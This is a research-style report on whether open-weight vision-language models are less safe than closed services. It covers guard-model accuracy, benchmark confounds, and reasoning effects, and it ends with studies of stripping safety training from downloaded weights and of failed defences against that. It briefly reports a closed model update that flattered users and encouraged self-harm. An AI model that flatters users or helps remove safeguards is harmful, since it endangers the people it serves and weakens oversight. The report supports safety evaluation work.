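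The output moderation filter was enough to bring both Mistral models to the same grade that GPT-4o, a leading closed model of the time, got through OpenAI's interface. But Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B got "Very Good" with no added moderation listed, so a small model's own training could do more for its grade than the filter did for the Mistral models. Ai2's OLMo 7B, also open-weight, got "Poor".

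These are older models, and the test used single written prompts in English. No public test seems to have run the same image prompts on a leading closed vision-language model with its filters on and then off. Only the developer could arrange such a test.

### Comparing a service with a bare model

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced a safety index that deliberately compares unlike systems. The company, which tests AI models independently, evaluates closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The index appears to use only text.

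Each model's score combines how often it refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, giving more weight to the refusals. The harmful requests are for things almost everyone condemns, such as help with mass-casualty weapons or child abuse. Artificial Analysis left out areas such as bias and political preference, where developers can reasonably disagree about the right answer.

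The setup is realistic for misuse because someone who wants help with a weapon has to get past a closed service's filters but has no reason to install any around a downloaded model. However, the index is an unfair test of training, since filters improve only the closed models' scores. A business that runs an open-weight model behind a guard model would also have a safer system than the index suggests.

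The index's launch article separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model, which helps but can't fully isolate the effect of training. If a service blocks 40 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 45 of the remaining 60, the combined refusal rate is 85%. The model refused 75% of the prompts that reached it, but nobody knows how it would have responded to the other 40. Its own refusal rate on all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 45%, if it would have answered those 40, to 85%, if it would have refused them.

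Closed services with filters are not all similarly safe. The research non-profit FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably breaking safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four closed models. An average for closed models therefore combines strong and weak filters, and strong and weak training.

### Guard models that read images

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add a guard model, and many are available. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares ten that accept images and have 3 to 12 billion parameters each.

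Mistral released one of the newest image-reading guard models, Shieldstral, in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Most guard models sort content into fixed categories, but with Shieldstral the deployer writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" As *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report, explains, the model produces a number z for each of the two possible answers, and the safety score is

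s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If z_yes is larger by 1, the score is 0.73. The standard threshold of 0.5 would flag the content, while a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful content past. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents the ability to adjust the threshold as the main attraction, since the same content may be appropriate for a security research tool but dangerous on a mental health platform.

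Developers usually report a guard model's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Mistral's model card for *Shieldstral 1.0* compares six guard models on three sets of images. The last column is the simple average of each model's three scores.

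| Guard model | VLGuard | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 97.7 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 83.8 |
| OmniGuard | 88.5 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 84.2 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| LlavaGuard | 69.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 71.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 61.3 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.9 | 30.8 | 21.9 | 37.5 |

Shieldstral's average is close to its 84.9 on text, but its scores vary widely. LlavaGuard did best on its own developers' test, which suggests that guard models do better on material like their training data. Shieldstral's 97.7 on VLGuard may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on unfamiliar images. Image training data was also scarce. Only about 4.5 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training examples include images, and some of those come from general-purpose collections that Mistral's team added, which supply mostly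 harmless examples.

F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one score. A score of 82 could mean that a guard catches 95% of harmful pictures and 72% of its flags are correct, or that it catches 72% of harmful pictures and 95% of its flags are correct. These two guards would work very differently for a deployer, and Mistral's published image results don't show which one its guard is closer to.

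The F1 score also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes an internal test set for ShieldGemma 2, a guard model that classifies only images. The set has about 500 synthetic examples for each of three policies. In the dangerous content part, 67% of examples are harmful, so a filter that flagged every image would have perfect recall, 67% precision and an F1 of 80. In the sexual content part, where 39% are harmful, the same filter would have an F1 of 56.

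Llama Guard 4 provides the clearest figures for false alarms. It has 12 billion parameters, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a companion to the Llama 4 models. Meta tested it on its own collection of model answers, and the model card hosted by NVIDIA gives these results:

| Type of conversation | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
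| Text in other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

With one image, Llama Guard 4 misses more than half of the harmful answers, though it catches 10 percentage points more than its predecessor, Llama Guard 3 Vision, at the same false alarm rate. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) also found it weaker on images, with an average F1 of 42.7 on image benchmarks and 60.0 on text benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 also scored poorly in a comparison by Mistral's team, which attributes this partly to the model being designed for conversations, since two of the three tests contain only images.

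Most users ask harmless questions, so a filter with a 9% false alarm rate can flag far more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers to questions with one image, and 1% of them are harmful. At Llama Guard 4's rates, the filter would correctly flag 41 answers and wrongly flag 891. If the service blocked every flagged answer, it would block about 22 harmless answers for each harmful one.

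Some guard models seem to react to suspicious wording more than to content. *Omni-UBench* (2026) paired harmless material with harmless instructions phrased like those in jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a guard model, wrongly flagged 37% of these prompts. Another test replaced all the harmful content with meaningless filler. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 99% of the prompts with text and an image, and the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B flagged 19%. A guard that flags nearly everything can have excellent recall on an ordinary benchmark even if it can't recognise harm.

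Filters are particularly weak against harm that arises only from combining a picture with text. The training procedure in *Shieldstral* labels a prompt containing both as unsafe if either the picture or the text is unsafe. Under that rule, a photograph of a front door with a question about opening it quietly would count as safe, because each is safe on its own. The input filter would therefore be trained to let the request through, though an output filter could still catch the burglary instructions in the answer.

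### How much of the gap a deployer could close

If an open-weight model gives harmful answers at rate m and a closed service does so at rate c, a filter has to block a share 1 − c/m of the open-weight model's harmful answers to lower the model's rate to c.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a large gap between open-weight and closed models that can be used to test this. It used harmful text requests with harmless pictures, including instructions not to refuse. With the pictures, attack success rates were 61% for Pixtral 12B and 50% for Pixtral Large, both open-weight, compared with 27% for GPT-5 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table adds three comparisons from the tests discussed earlier, with safe rates converted to harmful rates.

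| Comparison with images | Open-weight | Closed | Share a filter must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight, averages | 45.5% | 40.0% | 12% |
| MME-Safety, averages with Kimi-VL relabelled | 28.6% | 18.5% | 35% |
| Two Pixtral models against GPT-5 and Claude | 55.5% | 23.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL against GPT-5.2, under attack | 21.1% | 2.8% | 87% |

Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of harmful answers in Meta's single-image test. If it caught the same share here, it would more than close both gaps between averages. But it would cut the Pixtral models' average rate of harmful answers only to 32.7%, closing about 70% of their gap with GPT-5 and Claude. Qwen3-VL's rate under attack would fall to 12.5%, still more than four times GPT-5.2's.

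These estimates are probably optimistic for tests built around hidden harm, such as MME-Safety, because filters and models tend to miss the same cases. They may be pessimistic for the Pixtral comparison, where the harmful request is in the typed text. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers in English text conversations, and at that rate the Pixtral average would drop to 17%, below the two closed models. A better guard model might do more in all four comparisons. An ordinary deployer could plausibly remove most of the average default gap with a free guard model but would struggle to match the best closed service.

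The deployer would also have to deal with the filter's false alarms, though a filter doesn't have to block everything it flags. *SHIELD* (2025) describes a classifier that sits in front of a vision-language model and chooses between blocking a request, passing it on, and passing it on with instructions to steer the answer towards safe, educational content. When several rules apply, it picks the most restrictive. *SHIELD* used GPT-5 mini as one of its classifiers. A deployer who did the same would send every user's pictures to OpenAI, which defeats one of the main reasons for running a model privately.

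None of this constrains a malicious user. Mistral offers Shieldstral only for self-hosting, so it screens nothing until a deployer installs it and connects it to another model. Companies that host open-weight models can install and connect a guard model for their customers, but as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out, the protections on a developer's hosted service disappear when someone runs the weights on their own hardware. Removing a model's trained refusals takes at least some work, whereas a user can avoid a guard model by not downloading it.

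## Model size, capability and reasoning

The open-weight models in safety tests are often smaller and older than the closed ones, so some of the default gap may come from size and age. Newer and larger models from the same developer tend to give fewer harmful answers. It is harder to tell how much of the gap this explains, because closed developers rarely publish their models' sizes. Capability can also affect scores in either direction. A weak model may give a harmless answer only because it misread the picture, while a stronger one may notice a danger the weak one would miss.

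### Newer and larger Qwen models

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao et al., 2026) tested seven of Alibaba's small open-weight models on 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average attack success rate fell from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. Because all the models come from one developer, differences between companies can't explain the drop, but changes in training between versions could.

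Each of those averages covers two or three model sizes. The published results are detailed enough to separate the sizes for the two older versions:

| Attack success rate | 2 or 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.8% | 38.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller one differed by about 4 points in the older version and 17 in the newer one. Alibaba's changes between versions helped the larger model a lot and the smaller one hardly at all. Perhaps a model needs a certain size to benefit from better training, but nobody has tested that here.

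The improvement was also uneven across languages. Shi, Shao and colleagues compared English and Chinese with Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. The table shows attack success rates when the typed request is openly harmful and the image is harmless.

| | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 67.8% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| Eight other languages | 70.3% | 56.6% | 35.7% |
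| Difference | 2.5 points | 7.0 points | 11.9 points |

Attack success fell by 44 points in English and Chinese but by 35 in the other languages. The gap between the two language groups grew in the same way when a Qwen guard model judged the answers instead of GPT-5. German, French and Spanish have plenty of training text, so a general shortage of data doesn't fully explain the gap. Alibaba may have done most of its safety training in English and Chinese. Someone who reads an English safety score and then uses the model in Finnish will get less protection than expected.

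In a further test, Shi, Shao and colleagues added larger models. The attack success rate was 23.6% for Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters and 27.0% for Qwen3-VL with 32 billion, compared with 24.2% for Google's closed Gemini 3. The 11 smaller open-weight models in the main study averaged about 40%. Gemini 3's rate was therefore about 16 points below the average for the smaller models, but only about one point below the average for the two larger ones. The further test seems to have used fewer prompts, so these differences are approximate.

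Other results suggest that size matters most among very small models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a text-only study, covers four sizes of Qwen3. With step-by-step reasoning off, the share of unsafe answers fell from 47.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 31.7% at 1.7 billion and 16.4% at 4 billion, then rose slightly to 18.3% at 8 billion. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) covers three larger sizes, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, of Qwen3-VL, using image prompts from MM-SafetyBench. Attack success rates were 34.2%, 42.6% and 36.1% respectively, so the largest model was no safer than the smallest despite having almost 30 times as many parameters.

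### How the mix of models can create a gap

Suppose that openness has no effect on safety and only size matters. Small models have an attack success rate of 40%, medium ones 25% and large ones 10%, whoever develops them. A researcher tests ten models of each type:

| Size | Attack success rate | Open-weight models tested | Closed models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 6 | 1 |
| Medium | 25% | 3 | 3 |
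| Large | 10% | 1 | 6 |

The open-weight average is (6 × 40 + 3 × 25 + 1 × 10) / 10 = 32.5%, and the closed average is (1 × 40 + 3 × 25 + 6 × 10) / 10 = 17.5%. The researcher would report a gap of 15 percentage points, although open-weight and closed models of the same size have identical scores. Comparing models within each size band, or giving each band equal weight, would remove the gap.

This check is difficult because outsiders don't know which band a closed model is in. Price and speed are the closest substitutes, since developers sell cheaper, faster versions of their main models. Zhang and colleagues used this approach in DeepSight's three text-only honesty tests, which measure whether a model misleads people rather than whether it refuses. They compared open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters with larger ones, and closed "Flash" models with other closed models. The figures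 below are averages across the three tests, and higher is better.

| | Small or Flash | Larger or non-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 54.3% (4 models) | 64.3% (5 models) |
| Closed | 54.7% (2 models) | 70.0% (3 models) |

Small open-weight models did about as well as closed Flash models, but the larger closed models were almost 6 points ahead of the larger open-weight ones. Both groups have a similar mix of sizes, so the mix explains hardly any of the overall 4-point gap. Each combination of size and openness includes only two to five models, so one or two unusual models could easily account for the 6-point difference. On one test, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75%, while the other two large closed models scored 43% and 52%.

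### Language models in charge of a hospital robot

Size and age may also explain the large text-only gap in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, by Nakao and Takemoto. The median violation rate was 23.7% for 26 closed models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful written instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. A judge model counted a violation whenever the response broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

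Newer models tended to be safer. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61 across all 72 models, −0.40 among closed models and −0.46 among open-weight ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, about as high as those of the worst open-weight models. But age can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups' trend lines are roughly parallel, with closed models lower throughout.

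Among open-weight models, larger ones also tended to be safer, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.36. Meta's Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters.

Nakao and Takemoto did analyse size and date together, but only for 45 open-weight models. Their regression can be written as

violation rate = 0.692 − 0.105s − 0.130d,

where s is how far a model is above the average size and d is how far it is above the average release date. Both are in standard deviations, and size is on a logarithmic scale. A model that is one standard deviation larger and newer than average would have a predicted rate of 45.7%. To reach the closed median of 23.7%, it would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations above average on both. Few models in the sample could be that large and that new at once.

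The study can't control for size and date jointly when it compares open-weight with closed models, because the closed models' sizes aren't public. Many of the closed models are recent and probably large, so size and date together could explain much of the 49-point gap, but they could also leave a substantial part of it unexplained.

The choice of open-weight models also affects the comparison. Llama models make up 17 of the 46 and have an average violation rate of 80.7%. Several are medical versions that other groups fine-tuned from general Llama models also in the sample, which gives the least safe family extra weight. Indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain the closed models' lower violation rates, since across all 72 models, the violation rate had almost no correlation with how often a model refused harmless instructions.

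After adjusting for size and date, Nakao and Takemoto found no remaining differences between open-weight model families. This conflicts with image tests, which show large differences between models of similar size. The regression covered only four families, too few to rule out an effect of the developer. The study also tested written orders to a robot, and following those may depend on different training from handling images.

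### Safe because it misunderstood

If weaker models are less safe, correcting for capability should shrink the safety gap between open-weight and closed models. In some tests it would widen the gap, because a model that can't follow a harmful request can't help with it.

*MSTS* measures this directly. People read every response and marked harmless ones as "safe by accident" if the model had failed to recognise the danger. When a user wrote "I am going to eat this" with a picture of dishwasher tablets, the open-weight xGen-MM replied that it had no information about what the user was going to eat. That response counts towards a good safety score, even though it doesn't warn the user against eating the tablets.

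Across the seven open-weight models, all from 2024, 28.5% of responses were safe by accident, compared with an average of about 5% for the three closed models. The last column below shows the unsafe share of responses after excluding those that were safe by accident.

| Model | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Unsafe share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGen-MM | 14.0% | 54.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.3% | 53.0% | 15.5% |
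| MiniCPM-2.6 | 7.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Cambrian-8B | 2.5% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |

Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM look equally safe by the usual measure, but once accidental safety is excluded, Qwen2-VL's unsafe share is about twice MiniCPM's. Across all the models, the same correction raises the average unsafe share of open-weight models from 6.3% to 10.7% and leaves that of closed models at about 0.5%. Weak capability therefore probably hid part of the default gap in this test.

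The correction assumes that a model would treat the prompts it misunderstood like the ones it understood, which may be wrong. A model can also give an unsafe answer because it misunderstood, for example by approving of whatever the user is about to do. MiniCPM misunderstood less often and also gave fewer unsafe answers when the prompts were text-only, which is consistent with this.

Accidental safety is clearer in a comparison between languages. On the half of the prompts that ask "Should I…?", MiniCPM gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time in both English and Arabic. But only 5.0% of its English responses were safe by accident, compared with 82.0% of its Arabic ones. The model had mostly failed to understand the question in Arabic, so the equal unsafe rates don't mean it was equally safe in both languages.

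Shi, Shao and colleagues suspect that poor comprehension also makes some models look safer in their benchmark. When the harm was mainly in the image, attacks on the smaller models succeeded 34.4% of the time in English and Chinese, but 31.7% in the other eight languages. In one case, a model read an image about malware correctly in English and gave a dangerous answer, but misread the Arabic version and gave a harmless, irrelevant one. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate of these image-based attacks rose from 35.9% to 37.4% in the other eight languages, while it fell in English and Chinese. The newer version may have become better at reading images in those eight languages before it became better at refusing the harmful requests in them.

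Accidental safety may also explain why two findings about pictures that show harm without words seem to conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that models refuse these pictures less often than pictures containing a written request. In Lingua-SafetyBench, though, pictures without words had the lowest attack success rate, at 21.2%, against 35.5% for pictures of text and 40.1% for pictures that combine the two. Both findings can hold if models often miss the danger in a scene and describe it innocently, since such an answer is neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

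### Recognising harm in a combination

More capable models have an advantage when a picture and a sentence are dangerous only together, because a model has to work out their combined meaning before it can decide to refuse. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 17 models using 8,187 pairs of real photographs and text. One pair joins a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like.

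People labelled each picture, each text and each combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject for a legitimate reason, such as education. The models then labelled the combinations. They were right about 90% of the time when the picture and the text were both clearly unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when each was safe on its own and the combination was unsafe. Random guessing among the three labels would be right a third of the time. The weakest models did worse than that because they were misled by the harmless picture and text.

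The range of 20% to 55% is imprecise because the annotation statistics imply that only about 40 of the pairs are of this type, so a few different answers would change a model's score noticeably. The error analysis draws on far more examples. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had labelled the picture and the text correctly when given each alone, so a better image encoder wouldn't fix those errors. In the other 66%, the model had mislabelled at least one of the parts.

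Increasing model size helped up to a point. On a simpler version of the task that counted borderline content as safe, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score rose from 55.3 at 7 billion parameters to 64.7 at 32 billion, but only to 65.0 at 72 billion. Human annotators scored 91.0. About a third of the combinations are unsafe, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would score roughly 49. The open-weight GLM-4.1V scored 51.9, only slightly better. Yet it labelled 99.5% of the MSTS prompts correctly, because every prompt in that set is unsafe.

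A model can also recognise that a request is dangerous and still answer it. Palaskar and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe combinations when its instructions stressed harmlessness, but only 53.9% of the same combinations when they stressed helpfulness. Refusals of borderline combinations fell from 62.4% to 10.4%. The model's ability was the same in both cases, so instructions and training can matter as much as capability in determining which harmful requests a model answers.

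### Whether reasoning makes models safer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This could help with images, because the model can consider what the user might do with an object in a photograph. In DeepSight's image tests, reasoning models had an average safe rate of 0.5633, compared with 0.5383 for the others. In the text tests, the two groups were almost equal.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage with images to the model checking the picture against the text. The evidence is weak because they compared different models rather than the same models with reasoning on and off. The 2.5-point difference is also small compared with the 33-point range among the 13 models.

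The VLSU results show how misleading such a comparison can be. These are average F1 scores on the simpler task, calculated from the per-model results:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 59.1 (2 models) | 71.6 (6 models) |
| Open-weight | 62.2 (7 models) | 52.6 (2 models) |

Closed models with reasoning scored higher than closed models without it, but open-weight models with reasoning scored lower than those without it. The closed models without reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are older than most of the closed reasoning models, and the two open-weight reasoning models have only 9 and 11 billion parameters. Differences in age, size and training could explain the whole pattern. Still, closed models led overall by about 8 points, entirely because of the reasoning models. Among models without reasoning, the open-weight average was slightly higher.

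Palaskar and colleagues also prompted five models to analyse the picture, the text and their combination step by step before giving a label. On the original three-label task, this raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8 to 54.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 42.3 to 51.4. The three stronger models changed by a point or less. Prompting a model to reason can therefore bring out some unused ability, but even the best result was about 26 points below the human score.

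Several studies have found that reasoning makes models less safe. *SafeMLRM* (2025) compares five multimodal reasoning models with the four models they derive from, and reports attack success rates 25.89% higher for the reasoning models' answers. *Think in Safety* (2025) found an average increase of about 11.53% on jailbreak tests. The decline in safety was less evident on tests of whether a model detects danger, where some reasoning models did better than their base models. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model detect a hidden risk but also gives a determined user more to exploit.

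Those comparisons involve retrained models, so the extra training may have done the damage rather than the reasoning itself. Switching reasoning on and off in one model avoids this problem. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* does so for Qwen3 on text, and its share of unsafe answers rose with reasoning at every size:

| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
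| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

At 8 billion parameters, the increase was small enough that it could be chance, though *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found Qwen3-8B clearly less safe with reasoning on in a different text test. Reasoning itself therefore seems to make these models somewhat less safe. The effect is fairly small in the two larger models, and nobody has shown that it carries over to images in the same way.

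What a developer rewards during reasoning training probably matters more for safety than whether the model reasons. *SafeMLRM* calls the damage to safety a "reasoning tax", but *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) describes a way to avoid it, by having the model reflect on unsafe reasoning and correct it during reinforcement learning. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5-mini by 6.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 16.8 on safety measures, with no loss of helpfulness. The method's developers ran that comparison, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar tests.

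This is another reason open-weight models score lower on safety on average. Anyone can download a model and train it to reason, and a small team may do so without adding any safety examples. Safety would then suffer much as it did when researchers added vision to chat models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds little support for the claim that reasoning ability makes models safer. It does note that OpenAI's closed o1 and o3-mini are somewhat safer than open reasoning models, which could be due to better safety training, larger size or the filters around them.

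## Removing safeguards from downloaded weights

A safety score for an open-weight model applies to the version its developer released. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them, and in text-only tests some altered models have answered nearly every dangerous request. In recent image tests, the average gap between open-weight models as released and closed models is about 5 to 10 percentage points, so the gap after alteration can be many times larger. Training models to resist alteration has mostly failed so far. Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better for some kinds of knowledge. A few developers also test an altered copy before release to find out how much harm it could do.

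### What the holder of the weights controls

Safety training changes the same weights that store everything else a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can train them further or edit them directly, and either can weaken refusals. They can also run the model without a guard model and control everything it reads. The FAR.AI study *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards.

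The developer can neither see users removing safeguards from downloaded weights nor reverse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

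Altering a model takes some skill, but only one person has to do it, because the altered file is as easy to share as the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A user who wants a model without refusals can download one of those. Developers can also weaken safeguards by accident, so a model that several developers have modified may have lost some of its safety training without its latest user knowing.

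### Larger models have more to release

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) measures the modification gap in ten text-only models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, drawn from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families. The researchers removed the safeguards by retraining the models or editing their weights, then compared each altered model with its original.

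They needed a measure of how much practical help a model would give. A test with real weapons questions and correct answers would itself be dangerous to publish, so they multiplied two safer measurements:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on related factual questions.

The 1,111 dangerous requests concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The factual questions are multiple-choice and harmless in themselves, but a model with knowledge of the dangerous material tends to score higher on them.

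Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while altered versions answered up to 95%. Altering the models hardly changed their accuracy on the factual questions, so the safeguards had been suppressing answers without removing the knowledge. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The table applies the same two answer rates, 5% and 95%, to both models to isolate the effect of knowledge.

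| Biology, score out of 100 | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability with safeguards (5% answered) | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Capability without safeguards (95% answered) | 52.3 | 80.8 |
| Modification gap | 49.5 | 76.5 |

With safeguards in place, the larger and smaller models look almost equally harmless. Removing the safeguards reveals a gap that is 27 points wider for the larger model, entirely because of its greater knowledge. A larger model can even score better than a smaller one by default but worse after the safeguards are removed.

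The real difference between small and large models is probably greater than the difference in these scores. Each factual question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get 25% right by guessing. If we correct for guessing, the small model knows (55 − 25)/75 = 40% of the answers and the large one knows 80%, twice as many.

In other respects, the scores may be too high. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Retraining also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. But editing the weights left quality almost unchanged, so a developer can't assume that altering a model will make its answers worse.

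### Intact and altered models on terrorism requests

*Guardrails Under Test*, by the director of Tech Against Terrorism (Hadley, 2026), describes the group's pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The group, which works against terrorist use of the internet, sent the models written requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two of the models were versions that third parties had stripped of their safety training and put online. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

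Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. If every model gave the same number of answers, the 25 intact models must have refused about 61% of the time, compared with at most 11% and 0% for the two altered models. Hadley doesn't give separate results for the original versions of those two, so the comparison is with an average of quite different models.

Even the intact models complied with 17% of requests overall when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Altering a model therefore raises compliance by roughly 50 percentage points for someone willing to lie about their purpose, compared with 75 or more for someone who states it. Compliance doesn't guarantee useful help, because an altered model may have lost some ability along with its refusals. Each request also got only one attempt.

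The open-weight Falcon3 and the closed Claude ranked safest. Claude's result applies to anyone using Anthropic's service, while Falcon3's applies only to people who use the weights as released.

### Few measurements with images

Few studies have removed safety training from vision-language models. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) cite only one earlier example in *Compositional Unalignment*. They cut safety scores for versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by up to 65 points on requests that are harmful only when the image and text are combined.

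In the earlier study, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, on photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They then tested it on unrelated material, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of harmful behaviour) to 100. The original model scored 1.4 on ordinary questions about images. After fine-tuning, it scored 70.7 on those questions and 41.2 on text-only prompts.

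With the lightest fine-tuning tested, the score was 39.1 with images but only 1.2 with text. A developer who tested that version only with text would have concluded that nothing was wrong. The damage may have appeared mainly with images because all the training examples contained them. Training on harmful text might have produced the opposite pattern.

These scores come from ordinary questions, so they aren't attack success rates. Gulati and Raval also kept the worst of three answers to each question, which raises the average. They report the same score and margin of error for the lightest fine-tuning and for a separate experiment in which only 10% of the examples were harmful. That could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the claim that a little harmful data causes most of the damage needs a second test.

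The large text-only results probably carry over at least in part to vision-language models, because refusals of harmful pictures partly depend on mechanisms that developed for text. But no one seems to have measured how much dangerous practical help an altered model gives when it is shown images, for example by correcting someone's work from a photograph.

### Training models to resist alteration

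Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. One approach simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe despite them. Another, called circuit breaking, trains the model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material, so that even an altered version has trouble producing a coherent answer.

Defences against hostile fine-tuning look much stronger in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. Their developers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights), but independent teams have usually broken the same kinds of defence within a few hundred. Attackers can change settings that the original test held fixed, so a defence tuned to one version of an attack may fail against a slightly different one.

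*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, tested attempts to remove safeguards from 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against alteration. The team ran nine kinds of attack on each model, with 40 different settings per attack, or 360 attempts per model. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, because a model that agrees to every request but no longer works well is of little use.

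Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. In the most successful attempt, every model scored above 0.74, including all five hardened ones. A hardened model may still take more attempts to break, which could deter people with little time or skill, but that helps less if one persistent person succeeds and shares the result.

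Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult. Current methods make it somewhat harder, but not nearly hard enough for developers to rely on them.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Further training can remove a model's refusals because the knowledge they withhold is still in the weights. If the model never learned the material, an attacker needs good data to teach it, as well as access to the weights.

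In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on all the data and others on data from which a filter had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a specialist list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to bring back harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

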